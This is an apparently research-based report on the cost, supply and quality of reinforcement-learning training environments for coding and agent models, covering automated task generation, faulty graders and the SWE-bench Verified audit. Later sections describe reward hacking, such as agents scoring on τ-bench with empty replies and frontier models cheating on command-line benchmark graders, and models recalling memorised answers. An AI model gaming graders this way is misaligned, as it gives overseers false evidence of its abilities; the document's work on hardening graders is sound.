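Their calculation starts with the length of an attempt, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens. By August 2025, in Mechanize's experience, attempts at the newest training tasks averaged about 100,000, and a growth rate of five times a year implied 500,000 a year later. The authors assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and a price of $15 per million tokens, which is what customers then paid for the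 output of xAI's Grok 4. The cost of one training run is

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

Labs reuse tasks in research and in later training runs. Over five uses, the compute for a task costs $2,400 in total. Barber and Denain quote this as an estimate of what labs spend on compute per task, but it was a forecast for mid-2026. At the lengths Mechanize was seeing in August 2025, a task cost $96 per run, or $480 over five runs.

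Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. Greenblatt guessed that a hard software task might need 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total.

| Estimate | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, low | 100 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, high | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
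| Erdil and colleagues, lengths of August 2025 | 320 | $1.50 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, forecast for 2026 | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |

The two sides roughly agree on the number of attempts but disagree on the cost of each one, which depends on how long attempts are and how a lab should value its own computing power. Erdil and colleagues used the price customers pay, because a lab could sell them the same computing power. This is reasonable if customers would buy all the computing power the lab could sell. Otherwise the cost of running the chips is a better measure. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's cost of serving its models in 2025 was about 60% of its revenue. At that ratio, $2,400 becomes $1,440. The real cost is probably even lower, because part of an agent's transcript is text it reads, such as files and test results, and developers usually charge less for text a model reads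 than for text it writes.

Both estimates have implications for how much a lab should spend on the quality of each task. Greenblatt thought it could be reasonable to spend about as much on a task as on the compute to train on it, to within a factor of ten or so. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a lab that spends heavily on only one wastes most of its money. By this reasoning, a lab should use cheap tasks that software can generate in bulk if compute costs $10 per task, but should be willing to pay experts to spend days on a single task if compute costs $2,400.

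Matching the two sums is a crude rule, though. A more informative test is how much more a model would have to learn from an expensive task to justify the higher price. Suppose a lab can choose between a $100 task and a $1,000 task. If it spends $2,400 on compute for either one, the total cost rises from $2,500 to $3,400, so the $1,000 task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If the lab spends only $100 on compute, the total rises from $200 to $1,100, and the model has to learn at least 5.5 times as much.

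In August 2025, Mechanize predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Prices had not reached that level by early 2026, when Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000. Mechanize has a commercial interest in persuading labs to buy expensive tasks, but that doesn't make its reasoning wrong, and labs can check the length and cost of attempts against their own records.

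The same arithmetic applies to free public tasks. If a comparable task would cost $1,000 to buy and $2,400 to train on, getting it free cuts the lab's total cost by 29%. If training on it costs $10, the saving is 99%. As training becomes more expensive, a lab has less reason to use a public task just because it is free, and the task's quality matters more.

### Whether better environments are already part of the trend

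Greenblatt's essay was mainly about a different question, whether better environments would make AI progress jump above its existing trend. Some people expected such a jump in 2025 because they thought labs had put enormous computing power into RL while using poor environments.

Greenblatt replied that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Further improvements in environments would therefore help sustain the trend without pushing progress above it. Greenblatt thought that only about two advances in the previous 20 years had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at large scale, and training ever larger models to generate text.

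One objection is that labs had only recently begun to take environment quality seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that the extra effort would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful, and that labs shift effort like this all the time. Another objection is that AI systems would soon build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, with models helping people long before they could replace them. A model might need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to build a high-quality new class of environment mostly alone, which Greenblatt thought was perhaps three years away.

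Later evidence supports the claim that RL was already driving progress. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They attribute 18 months of improvement to what OpenAI did after the initial training on text, including much more RL. Their account does not separate the effect of better environments from that of more computing power, which RL also needs.

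The forecast that progress would stay on trend is harder to test for the same reason. Fleet's annualized revenue grew about sixtyfold in a few months, but Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about fourfold a year. If progress in 2026 ran well ahead of the trend Greenblatt had in mind, better environments would be only one of several possible causes. The guess about AI-built environments may have been too cautious, since one developer described about 800,000 automatically checked software tasks in 2026. But its pipelines mostly applied known methods at scale, which is easier than inventing a new class of environment.

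Even if Greenblatt was right that better environments are part of the trend, they could still have an effect. Suppose AI gains ten units of capability a year, three of them from better environments. A forecaster who extends the trend should predict ten units for next year, without adding another three. But without better environments, progress would fall to seven units if labs had no other use for the effort.

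In practice they would have other uses for it, as Greenblatt's answer to the first objection implies. If that other work were nearly as productive, progress might fall only to nine and a half units. Conversely, a public release saves a lab some work, and the lab moves that effort to something almost as useful. This gives evaluators reason to expect a modest effect from any one source of environments, but no reason to assume the effect is zero. Past public releases are part of the trend too, so forecasters who extend it already include whatever SWE-bench contributed.

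### Where supply is thin

Public environments are hardest to replace where labs can't easily buy or build similar ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Wing VC similarly says that coding and computer use succeeded early because the work is worth a lot of money, software can record each step, and the results are fairly easy to check.

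Demand is still greatest for coding tasks. Mathematics tasks are plentiful too, but one interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, and a founder said they improve a model's wider abilities less than other tasks do. Vendors have since moved into office work. In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Stanciuc reports that by October the start-up Plato was paying professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads. Kourabi and Patel also mention chip design and biology, and say spending on photography, music and design has picked up.

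Most large white-collar professions will probably have a vendor soon. The gaps are probably in work that fails one of the founder's two conditions, because either few customers would pay for it or nobody knows how to grade it well.

Work with few paying customers might include tasks in less widely spoken languages, the duties of small public agencies, and research into whether AI systems deceive their operators. A lab would be unlikely to buy environments for such work, so replaceability is low. But the lab may ignore a free environment for the same reason. A release speeds up a capability only if somebody trains on it, and running the tasks costs money even when the tasks are free.

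Labs want environments for valuable work that is hard to grade. A neolab researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in the quality of their design, which the tests do not measure. In finance or law, the quality of a decision may become clear only after an audit or a dispute. Vendors have strong reasons to sell environments for this work, but they lack a reliable grader. An evaluator who invented and published one could make a larger difference than the number of tasks would suggest, because labs could apply the method to thousands of their own tasks.

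Low sales can also make AI research environments seem scarcer than they are, because labs may have large private collections. Labs have good reasons to build these environments themselves, since they know the subject better than most vendors and want to keep their plans secret. For research skills that a lab uses every day, it is safer to assume that a public environment is highly replaceable.

Vendors can start selling similar environments while an evaluator is still building one. An environment for accounting software begun in early 2026 would have had commercial competitors by October. Evaluators should therefore estimate how replaceable an environment will be on its expected release date, and those with long projects should revise the estimate before deciding what to publish.

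## How tasks are generated automatically

Labs can also generate tasks with software, often for a few cents or dollars each instead of the hundreds of dollars vendors charge. The main methods are public, and they largely determine how easily a lab could replace a public set of tasks.

### Mining past bug fixes

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated SWE-bench's method, including the installation work that its makers had done by hand. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. They kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved a single issue, and it changed 1 to 15 files, including both tests and other code. About 153,400 candidates remained.

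The researchers then grouped the candidates by project version. For each group, a model read files such as the project's installation guide and wrote a recipe of commands for installing the software and running its tests. It could write up to three recipes and revise them using error messages. Finally, the researchers ran the tests from each pull request with and without the human fix, as in SWE-bench, and kept the candidates that passed this check.

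This process produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, using 4.7% of the original pull requests. The early filters removed about two-thirds of the pull requests, and only 14% of the rest became tasks. Installation was a major obstacle, since the model found a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. But the low yield matters little to a lab, because GitHub has plenty of pull requests and software does the sorting.

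The process is better at checking that a task runs than at checking that it is fair. Badertdinov and colleagues trained another model on human judgments of SWE-bench tasks so that it could label each new task for clarity and test quality. The model was right about clarity 79% of the time, but 329 of the 413 validation examples had the same label, so always guessing that label would have been right 80% of the time. It was right about whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common label.

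A year later, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 20 programming languages. It narrowed 29.5 million pull requests to 583,809 candidates and then to 32,079 tasks. An agent that could try commands and react to errors now handled installation. With one attempt per repository, it succeeded in about 20% of them. In a separate test on 103 repositories, the best set-up succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. A lab that paid for more attempts could therefore get many more tasks from the same code.

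Alibaba's Qwen team has mined GitHub for tasks on the largest scale. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes 807,693 environments that an agent built from pull requests, about 350 times the number of tasks in SWE-bench.

### Inserting bugs and writing bug reports

*SWE-smith* reverses the order of work by starting with one working installation of each repository and then breaking the code. A model may add an error to a function, rewrite the function from its description and get it wrong, or undo an old pull request. An ordinary program can also make mechanical changes, such as deleting a loop, and the method can combine several small bugs into a larger one. About half of the candidate bugs broke at least one test that used to pass, and the method keeps only those. A model then writes a bug report from the code change, a failing test and the test's output.

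This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. It cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The $1,360 covers bug reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. Reports for the rest, at about 2.5 cents each, would bring the total to roughly $2,400, or 5 cents per task.

Models learn more from some kinds of bugs than from others. In a small comparison in *SWE-smith*, models trained on deliberately inserted errors resolved 5.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while those trained on faulty rewrites or undone pull requests resolved about 9%. Accidental mistakes probably resemble real bugs more closely.

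In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) generated tasks without needing human-written bug reports. They started from commits (the saved changes that make up a project's history), most of which have no linked issue. They used rules and a model to pick out promising commits, found working installations partly by hand, and generated tests where a commit had none. A model then wrote the bug report from the code change and the failing tests. This produced 8,135 tasks, and the method yielded over 2.5 times as many tasks as relying on GitHub issues. Models trained on 400 examples from generated tasks scored 27.8%, compared with 28.0% for models trained on 400 examples from real issues.

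A later method trains a model specifically to write bugs. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real fixes from public collections, including SWE-rebench and SWE-Gym, and used them to train a small model to turn correct code into faulty code. Three software engineers compared bugs from the stronger of two versions of the model with real ones from SWE-bench Verified, and judged the generated bug more likely to occur in real development 61% of the time. After 200 attempts on each file, 88% of the model's usable bugs were still distinct.

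Four coding agents resolved only 17% to 37% of these tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard. It could also mean that some of the bug reports leave out information an agent needs, since the automatic checks confirm only that a bug breaks a test.

### Environments that models write from scratch

Most other kinds of work have no archive of solved problems with tests attached, so models have to write the software, the data, the tasks and the graders. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that produced 1,827 environments this way. The agent builds an environment and a set of tools, then writes a task with a solution and a program that checks the answer. It then makes the task harder over several rounds, adding tools if the existing ones aren't enough.

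*Agent World Model* (2026) starts with the tasks. A model writes ten tasks for each scenario, then designs a database that makes them possible, fills it with sample data, and writes the functions an agent will need. When a step fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Writing the tasks first helps make them feasible but also simplifies them. They cannot involve clicking through pages, and the agent is always already logged in.

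In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), models rebuild a website and write tasks for it, such as sorting apartments by price and naming the first one. Each task comes with a program that inspects the site's final state and returns a reward of 0 or 1.

Generated tasks can look harder than they are. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that when a model writes a task in a single pass, other models of similar ability can often solve it despite its convoluted wording. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts from existing "seed" tasks and makes them harder, easier or more varied to suit the model in training. A lab could use either public tasks or its own as seeds.

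### What a generated task costs

Published costs range from a few cents to tens of dollars because developers count them differently. The most complete account is in *daVinci-Env* (2026), which describes OpenSWE, a collection of about 45,000 software environments.

| Source | Output | Reported cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-smith* | 50,137 tasks | $1,360 | 3 cents, or 5 with a report for every bug |
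| *SWE-rebench V2* | 32,079 tasks | About $1,900 for the installation agent | 6 cents |
| *Envs-FORGE* | 100 environments | 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens | 34 to 43 cents at $15 per million tokens |
| *daVinci-Env* | About 45,000 environments | $891,000 | $19.66 |

The figure for SWE-rebench V2 excludes about 26,400 hours of computing time for building and testing candidate tasks, or about 50 minutes per finished task. Almost all of OpenSWE's figure is the cost of graphics processors. Its developers spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks to select those of suitable difficulty, which brings the total to about $32 per environment. That is still less than a sixth of $200, the low end of vendors' usual price range.

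### How many generated tasks are faulty

Running the tests before and after the human fix shows that one correct solution passes, but not that other correct solutions pass or that wrong ones fail. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked both on tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Scale-SWE, which comes from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), divides task creation among three agents, with one building the environment, one writing the tests and one writing the problem statement.

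Liu and colleagues first removed the 15% of tasks that they could not run or validate. For each of the remaining 17,861 tasks, a language model wrote both correct and incorrect alternative fixes and ran the task's tests on them.

| Collection | Tasks judged | Accept a wrong fix | Reject a correct fix | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 28% | 8% | 59% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 22% | 23% | 33% |
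| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 36% | 18% | 40% |
| All | 17,861 | 30% | 18% | 42% |

The sound tasks include some whose instructions the model had to rewrite. Most of the other tasks had tests that checked something other than the problem, or a human fix that did not fully solve it.

One task from the image library Pillow has a very weak grader. The issue asks for a function to flip every pixel of a black-and-white image, but the test runs the function and ignores the result, so a "fix" that returns the image unchanged earns full reward. The grader for a task from a Microsoft Azure tool is too strict. The tool's help text lacks an option, but a fix that prints the missing option fails because the test checks the function's return value, not what it prints.

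*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher rate of unfair tests in SWE-Gym. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix, and in a cleaned set, 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. Two leading models examined each condition in the tests separately, which probably explains part of the difference from the 18% above. The 55% may be somewhat too high, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33.

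People wrote SWE-Gym's bug reports and tests, so bad writing by models is not the only cause of these faults. Programmers write tests to protect a fix they have already chosen, and those tests are poorly suited to grading the work of someone who has seen only the bug report. Scale-SWE has a model write the instructions from the tests, which makes the two agree more often but does not make the tests better at rejecting wrong answers. Scale-SWE has the highest share of tests that accept wrong answers.

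Programming puzzles are easier to specify. In *X-Coder* (2026), people checked 150 generated puzzles and found that 90% were well defined and 87% had a correct reference solution. Nearly all the wrong test answers came from one mistake that a simple filter could remove.

Faults are most common in the tasks that look hardest, which is where labs most need good ones. Zhang and colleagues found unfair tests in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A lab that uses low pass rates to find hard tasks will therefore collect many broken ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, reports the same pattern and concludes that checking a solution has become harder than producing one. The team built a model to screen tasks, and it was much better at judging whether the instructions were clear than whether the tests matched the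 instructions.

Some faults can be repaired automatically. Liu and colleagues had an agent strengthen the 5,351 sets of tests that accepted wrong fixes, and 92% of the new versions passed a final check. That check was weak because it required only that the human fix pass and the original code fail, which was already true of the old tests. Training results are better evidence that the repairs helped. On the same 4,889 tasks, a model trained with the stronger tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, but training with the old tests produced no more than 55.5% in 350 updates.

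Zhang and colleagues detected no gain from stronger tests, but their tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches. Removing or repairing tasks with unfair tests improved results by 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks, though only 184 of 588 repair attempts succeeded.

Repair agents can also do damage. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares ways of checking generated websites, using 80 sites that people had audited. A single model asked to look for faults found more of them, but this also led to more "repairs" of things that were not broken.

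### Whether automation makes public tasks redundant

For ordinary bug fixing, the claim is mostly right. Automation supplies far more tasks than any benchmark, covers thousands of repositories instead of a dozen, and does most of the installation work. High fault rates do not change this conclusion much. If only 42% of a lab's million tasks are sound, it still has 420,000 useful ones. Adding 1,000 flawless public tasks would then speed the lab up by about 25 minutes a year, compared with 10 minutes if all its tasks were sound.

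Automated methods are much worse at producing long, realistic tasks. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 3 files and 34 lines. Badertdinov and colleagues note that each task has to fit in one container, which excludes many systems made up of several services and outside databases. Mining pull requests would not produce tasks or graders like those in *SWE-Marathon* (2026). Its 20 tasks, such as reproducing a software library or a commercial product, would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Its graders combine ordinary tests with speed requirements, comparisons with a reference program and, for some products, an agent that tries out the interface.

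Twenty tasks are still very few for training. A lab would probably gain more from studying how the graders work and building its own.

### Why methods may matter more than tasks

A public task set has a fixed size, but a lab can run a public method for generating tasks on as much code as it likes, including private code. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model developer Z.ai used a pipeline based on the public tool RepoLaunch to build more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes how the tool installs a repository, runs its tests and reads the results, so that people only have to design the tasks. Even if Z.ai could have built 90% of those environments just as soon without the tool, the other 1,000 would equal a release of 1,000 tasks that the company had no other way to get.

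Kourabi and Patel expect frontier labs to mine pull requests, as SWE-rebench does, and then add bugs to the same repositories, as SWE-smith does. This is an informed guess, since the labs do not publish their methods.

Benchmark makers developed several of these methods. Four of SWE-bench's seven authors also worked on SWE-smith, and the SWE-rebench team uses its pipeline to supply a benchmark with new tasks.

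Methods for generating tasks are replaceable. SWE-smith and R2E-Gym both appeared in April 2025, and SWE-rebench followed in May. If any one of those teams had published nothing, labs could have used another team's approach within weeks. SWE-bench is more likely to have made a difference, because all three methods build on its approach of running tests before and after a fix. But this is ordinary practice in software, so someone else might soon have used it to make tasks.

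Methods for finding and repairing faulty tasks may now be more useful than methods for generating new ones. Suppose a lab has 800,000 generated tasks and 30% of them accept wrong fixes, the rate Liu and colleagues found. A published method that repaired a tenth of the faulty tasks would improve 24,000 tasks, more than SWE-rebench contains. Zhang and colleagues have released their full audit process along with 1,087 checked tasks, and the process could well have a larger effect than the tasks. Labs are also working on this problem (the Qwen team's screening model is one example), so a public method will help most if it catches faults that their own checks miss.

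## What evaluators' design skill and human validation add

A lab with a million tasks could still gain from 1,000 public ones if the public ones were much better. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used" were probably the best at building training tasks. If their skill is scarce, a lab may not be able to replace a good public environment just by spending more money.

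Design skill covers several kinds of work, though, and some of them help training much more than others.

| Work | Does it help training? | Does it help measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Only if a developer wants the skill | Yes |
| Selecting tasks of useful difficulty | Yes, if the model sometimes succeeds | Yes, especially if models still mostly fail |
| Writing graders that resist reward hacking | Yes | Yes |
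| Having people check that tasks are clear, fair and solvable | Yes | Yes |
| Timing people on the tasks | Very little | Yes |

### Choosing tasks and their difficulty

Evaluators and labs often start from different questions when they design tasks. Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In AXRP's 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she explained that METR begins with a story of how a model could cause serious harm. It works out which activities that would involve, such as finding computers to run on, and then turns them into repeatable tests. A lab that starts from what customers will pay for would probably not choose the same activities, so its tasks are a poor substitute for METR's.

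Evaluators have no such advantage in ordinary coding or office work. Labs can see where their products fail, and Barber and Denain note that developers such as Cursor can build training tasks from user data. One of their interviewees thought a very heavy user of coding agents might judge the limits of current models better than an AI researcher would.

Labs can also select tasks for difficulty without much help. Barnes observed that people are bad at guessing what models will find hard, partly because tasks that are quick to write or collect tend to be easy for models. A lab can instead run its newest model on each task and count the successes, which costs about $96 for 64 attempts on Mechanize's August 2025 figures. An outside evaluator usually cannot do this with an unreleased model, so it may publish tasks that are already too easy for the lab that downloads them.

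### How OpenAI had people check SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, organised by the frontier lab OpenAI, shows what careful human checking involves. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming able to work autonomously, which it treats as a possible danger. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tasks seemed impossible and made models look weaker than they were. One task came from a bug report about a function that ignored an option. To pass the test, an agent had to add a warning worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the agent could not see.

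OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants. Three developers then separately gave each task two scores from 0 to 3, one for how much necessary information the bug report left out and one for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid fixes. They also estimated how long a developer would need for the fix and flagged any other major problem.

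OpenAI removed a task if any of the three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague bug reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Because of these and other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 that were left, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could.

This rule discards good tasks as well as bad ones. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, three reviewers would remove 27% of them. OpenAI admitted that its filter was probably too strict, but a benchmark needs only a few hundred tasks that people can trust. A developer collecting thousands of training tasks might prefer to remove only those that most reviewers flagged.

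OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the best publicly available agent software, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the human-checked version. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Training also benefits, but probably less, because an impossible task wastes computing time without teaching the model anything wrong. This fits the modest gain that Zhang, Xu and colleagues got by removing or repairing unfair tasks.

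OpenAI did not say what the project cost. The 1,699 tasks needed about 5,100 reviews. If each review took half an hour and reviewers were paid $60 an hour, both of which are guesses, the total was about $150,000, or about $300 for each task OpenAI kept. A lab can easily afford that for a few thousand tasks. Reviewing 800,000 generated tasks the same way would cost $72 million and take 1.2 million hours of skilled work, so at that scale people can realistically check only a sample.

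### What the reviewers missed

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They concluded that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

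In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the bug report did not describe. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

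The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, so the results could hardly have shown further improvement in programming.

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models remembered some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from Django's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or specific details of some tasks. A higher score might therefore come from having seen more of the answers, so OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A task whose answer the model remembers is also worse for training than an impossible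 one, because RL rewards the model for recalling the answer.

The 2024 reviewers had to judge each test mostly by reading it. Models at the time failed most of the tasks, so a failure was weak evidence that a task was faulty. By 2026, o3 solved so many tasks that the engineers could look for faults among the ones it failed. A lab with a strong unreleased model can search for faults this way before outside evaluators can.

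OpenAI organised both the checking and the audit, so labs can do this work. But OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified with the academics who made SWE-bench, and it credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults. Outsiders offer this kind of criticism of public benchmarks but not of a lab's private tasks.

### Graders in widely used benchmarks

Evaluators' own record is mixed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from universities, Amazon and the UK AI Safety Institute, assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. The three sections of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist cover whether agents can solve a task if, and only if, they have the skill it is meant to test, whether the grading matches real success, and how the makers report results. Seven benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven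 had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

One of the ten, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader also accepts an empty reply, so an agent that always replied with nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated inputs missed too many cases. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.

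Such faults do more damage in training than in measurement. Suppose a developer trains an agent with GRPO on the forbidden ticket change. Attempts that return nothing earn a reward of 1 and attempts that change the ticket earn 0, so each update makes the agent more likely to return nothing. An evaluator who finds the fault can correct the grader and rerun the test, but a developer who finds it late may have to repeat the training.

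More recent benchmarks have weak graders too. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. The models managed to cheat on 409 (22%) of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. The makers of popular benchmarks may still be the best people to build training environments, but many of their graders would need more work before a lab could safely train on them.

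A grader can also become unsound after its release. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that a loophole can be harmless until agents are capable enough to find it. The software a task depends on also becomes outdated, and Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it has validated on its own systems. Human validation therefore has to continue after release, and an environment gradually becomes less useful for both training and measurement once its makers stop maintaining it.

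Software can now do part of this maintenance. Zeng and colleagues had one agent search for ways to cheat while another repaired the grader. They accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating fell from 70% to 12%, while its success rate when working honestly fell only from 93% to 91%. The model that made the repairs was weaker than Opus 5. The repairs helped less when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, where its success rate at cheating fell from 99% to 63%. Even so, a lab can run the method on thousands of tasks, which makes an evaluator's skill at ordinary grader repair easier to replace.

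### What human baselines are for

METR has timed people on a large scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours, with seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in AI research engineering. They added 66 very short tasks of their own. People made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

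Of these attempts, 558 were on HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 succeeded. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST it paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. The researchers still had to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks.

In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one member of the team said METR had spent over $150,000 on the human attempts, and more on the software for running them and on payments to people who contributed tasks. If the whole $150,000 went on the 82 longer tasks that people attempted, METR spent about $1,800 per task, close to the top of the range that vendors usually charge for a finished task.

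METR needed the times to measure what it calls a model's time horizon. Its formula for an agent's chance of completing a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the typical time of the people who succeeded, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so a model with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, one of the researchers, said the main novelty was a single measure that works across different benchmarks.

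GRPO doesn't use these times. A developer could use them to sort tasks by difficulty, since models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. But running the model 64 times measures difficulty more directly, at about a twentieth of the cost. Human time can also be a poor predictor of how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

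The times also depend on whom the evaluator hires. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results matched the contractors' times better, so a time horizon probably reflects how long the work takes a skilled newcomer. Experts on a project may finish the same work much faster.

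For training, a person's success on a task matters more than how long they took, because success proves that the task is possible. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is impossible. Kwa and colleagues think many of their contractors failed because they lacked the right expertise or because the pay encouraged them to give up early. Barnes recalled that an Anthropic engineer scored nothing on one METR test after spending the whole session on an ambitious idea that did not work.

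Some evaluators publish benchmarks without any human comparison. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) checks its own benchmark against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and names the missing baseline of human researchers as the main gap. Without that baseline, the scores are harder to interpret, but the tasks are just as useful for training. Conversely, an evaluator can add human completion times to an existing benchmark with very little risk of speeding up progress in the models it measures.

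### Whether expert-written tasks train models well

The clearest training experiment comes from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of writing, scheduling and planning prompts, each with many requirements. For every prompt, one expert wrote a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria, and a second expert reviewed the work. A language model then judged whether a response met each criterion.

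The experts tested every criterion on the judging model. They graded a sample response by hand and checked that the model gave the same verdict. They then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the model's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model flagged the words "his heart", so the experts rewrote the criterion to specify the poetic device.

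Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of their 1,000 training prompts and kept the rest for testing. The reward was the share of criteria that a response met, so a response that met 28 of 30 criteria earned more than one that met 15. The model could therefore learn from a prompt even if it never met every criterion.

| Test | Before training | After training |
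|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints prompts kept for testing, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, another test of following instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |

A model about 60 times larger that lacked this training met 73.9% of the criteria in the first test. Other teams wrote AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, so the small model had probably learned more than how to satisfy Surge's judge. Every training prompt was a single request, yet the score for remembering instructions over a long conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, one of the largest gains.

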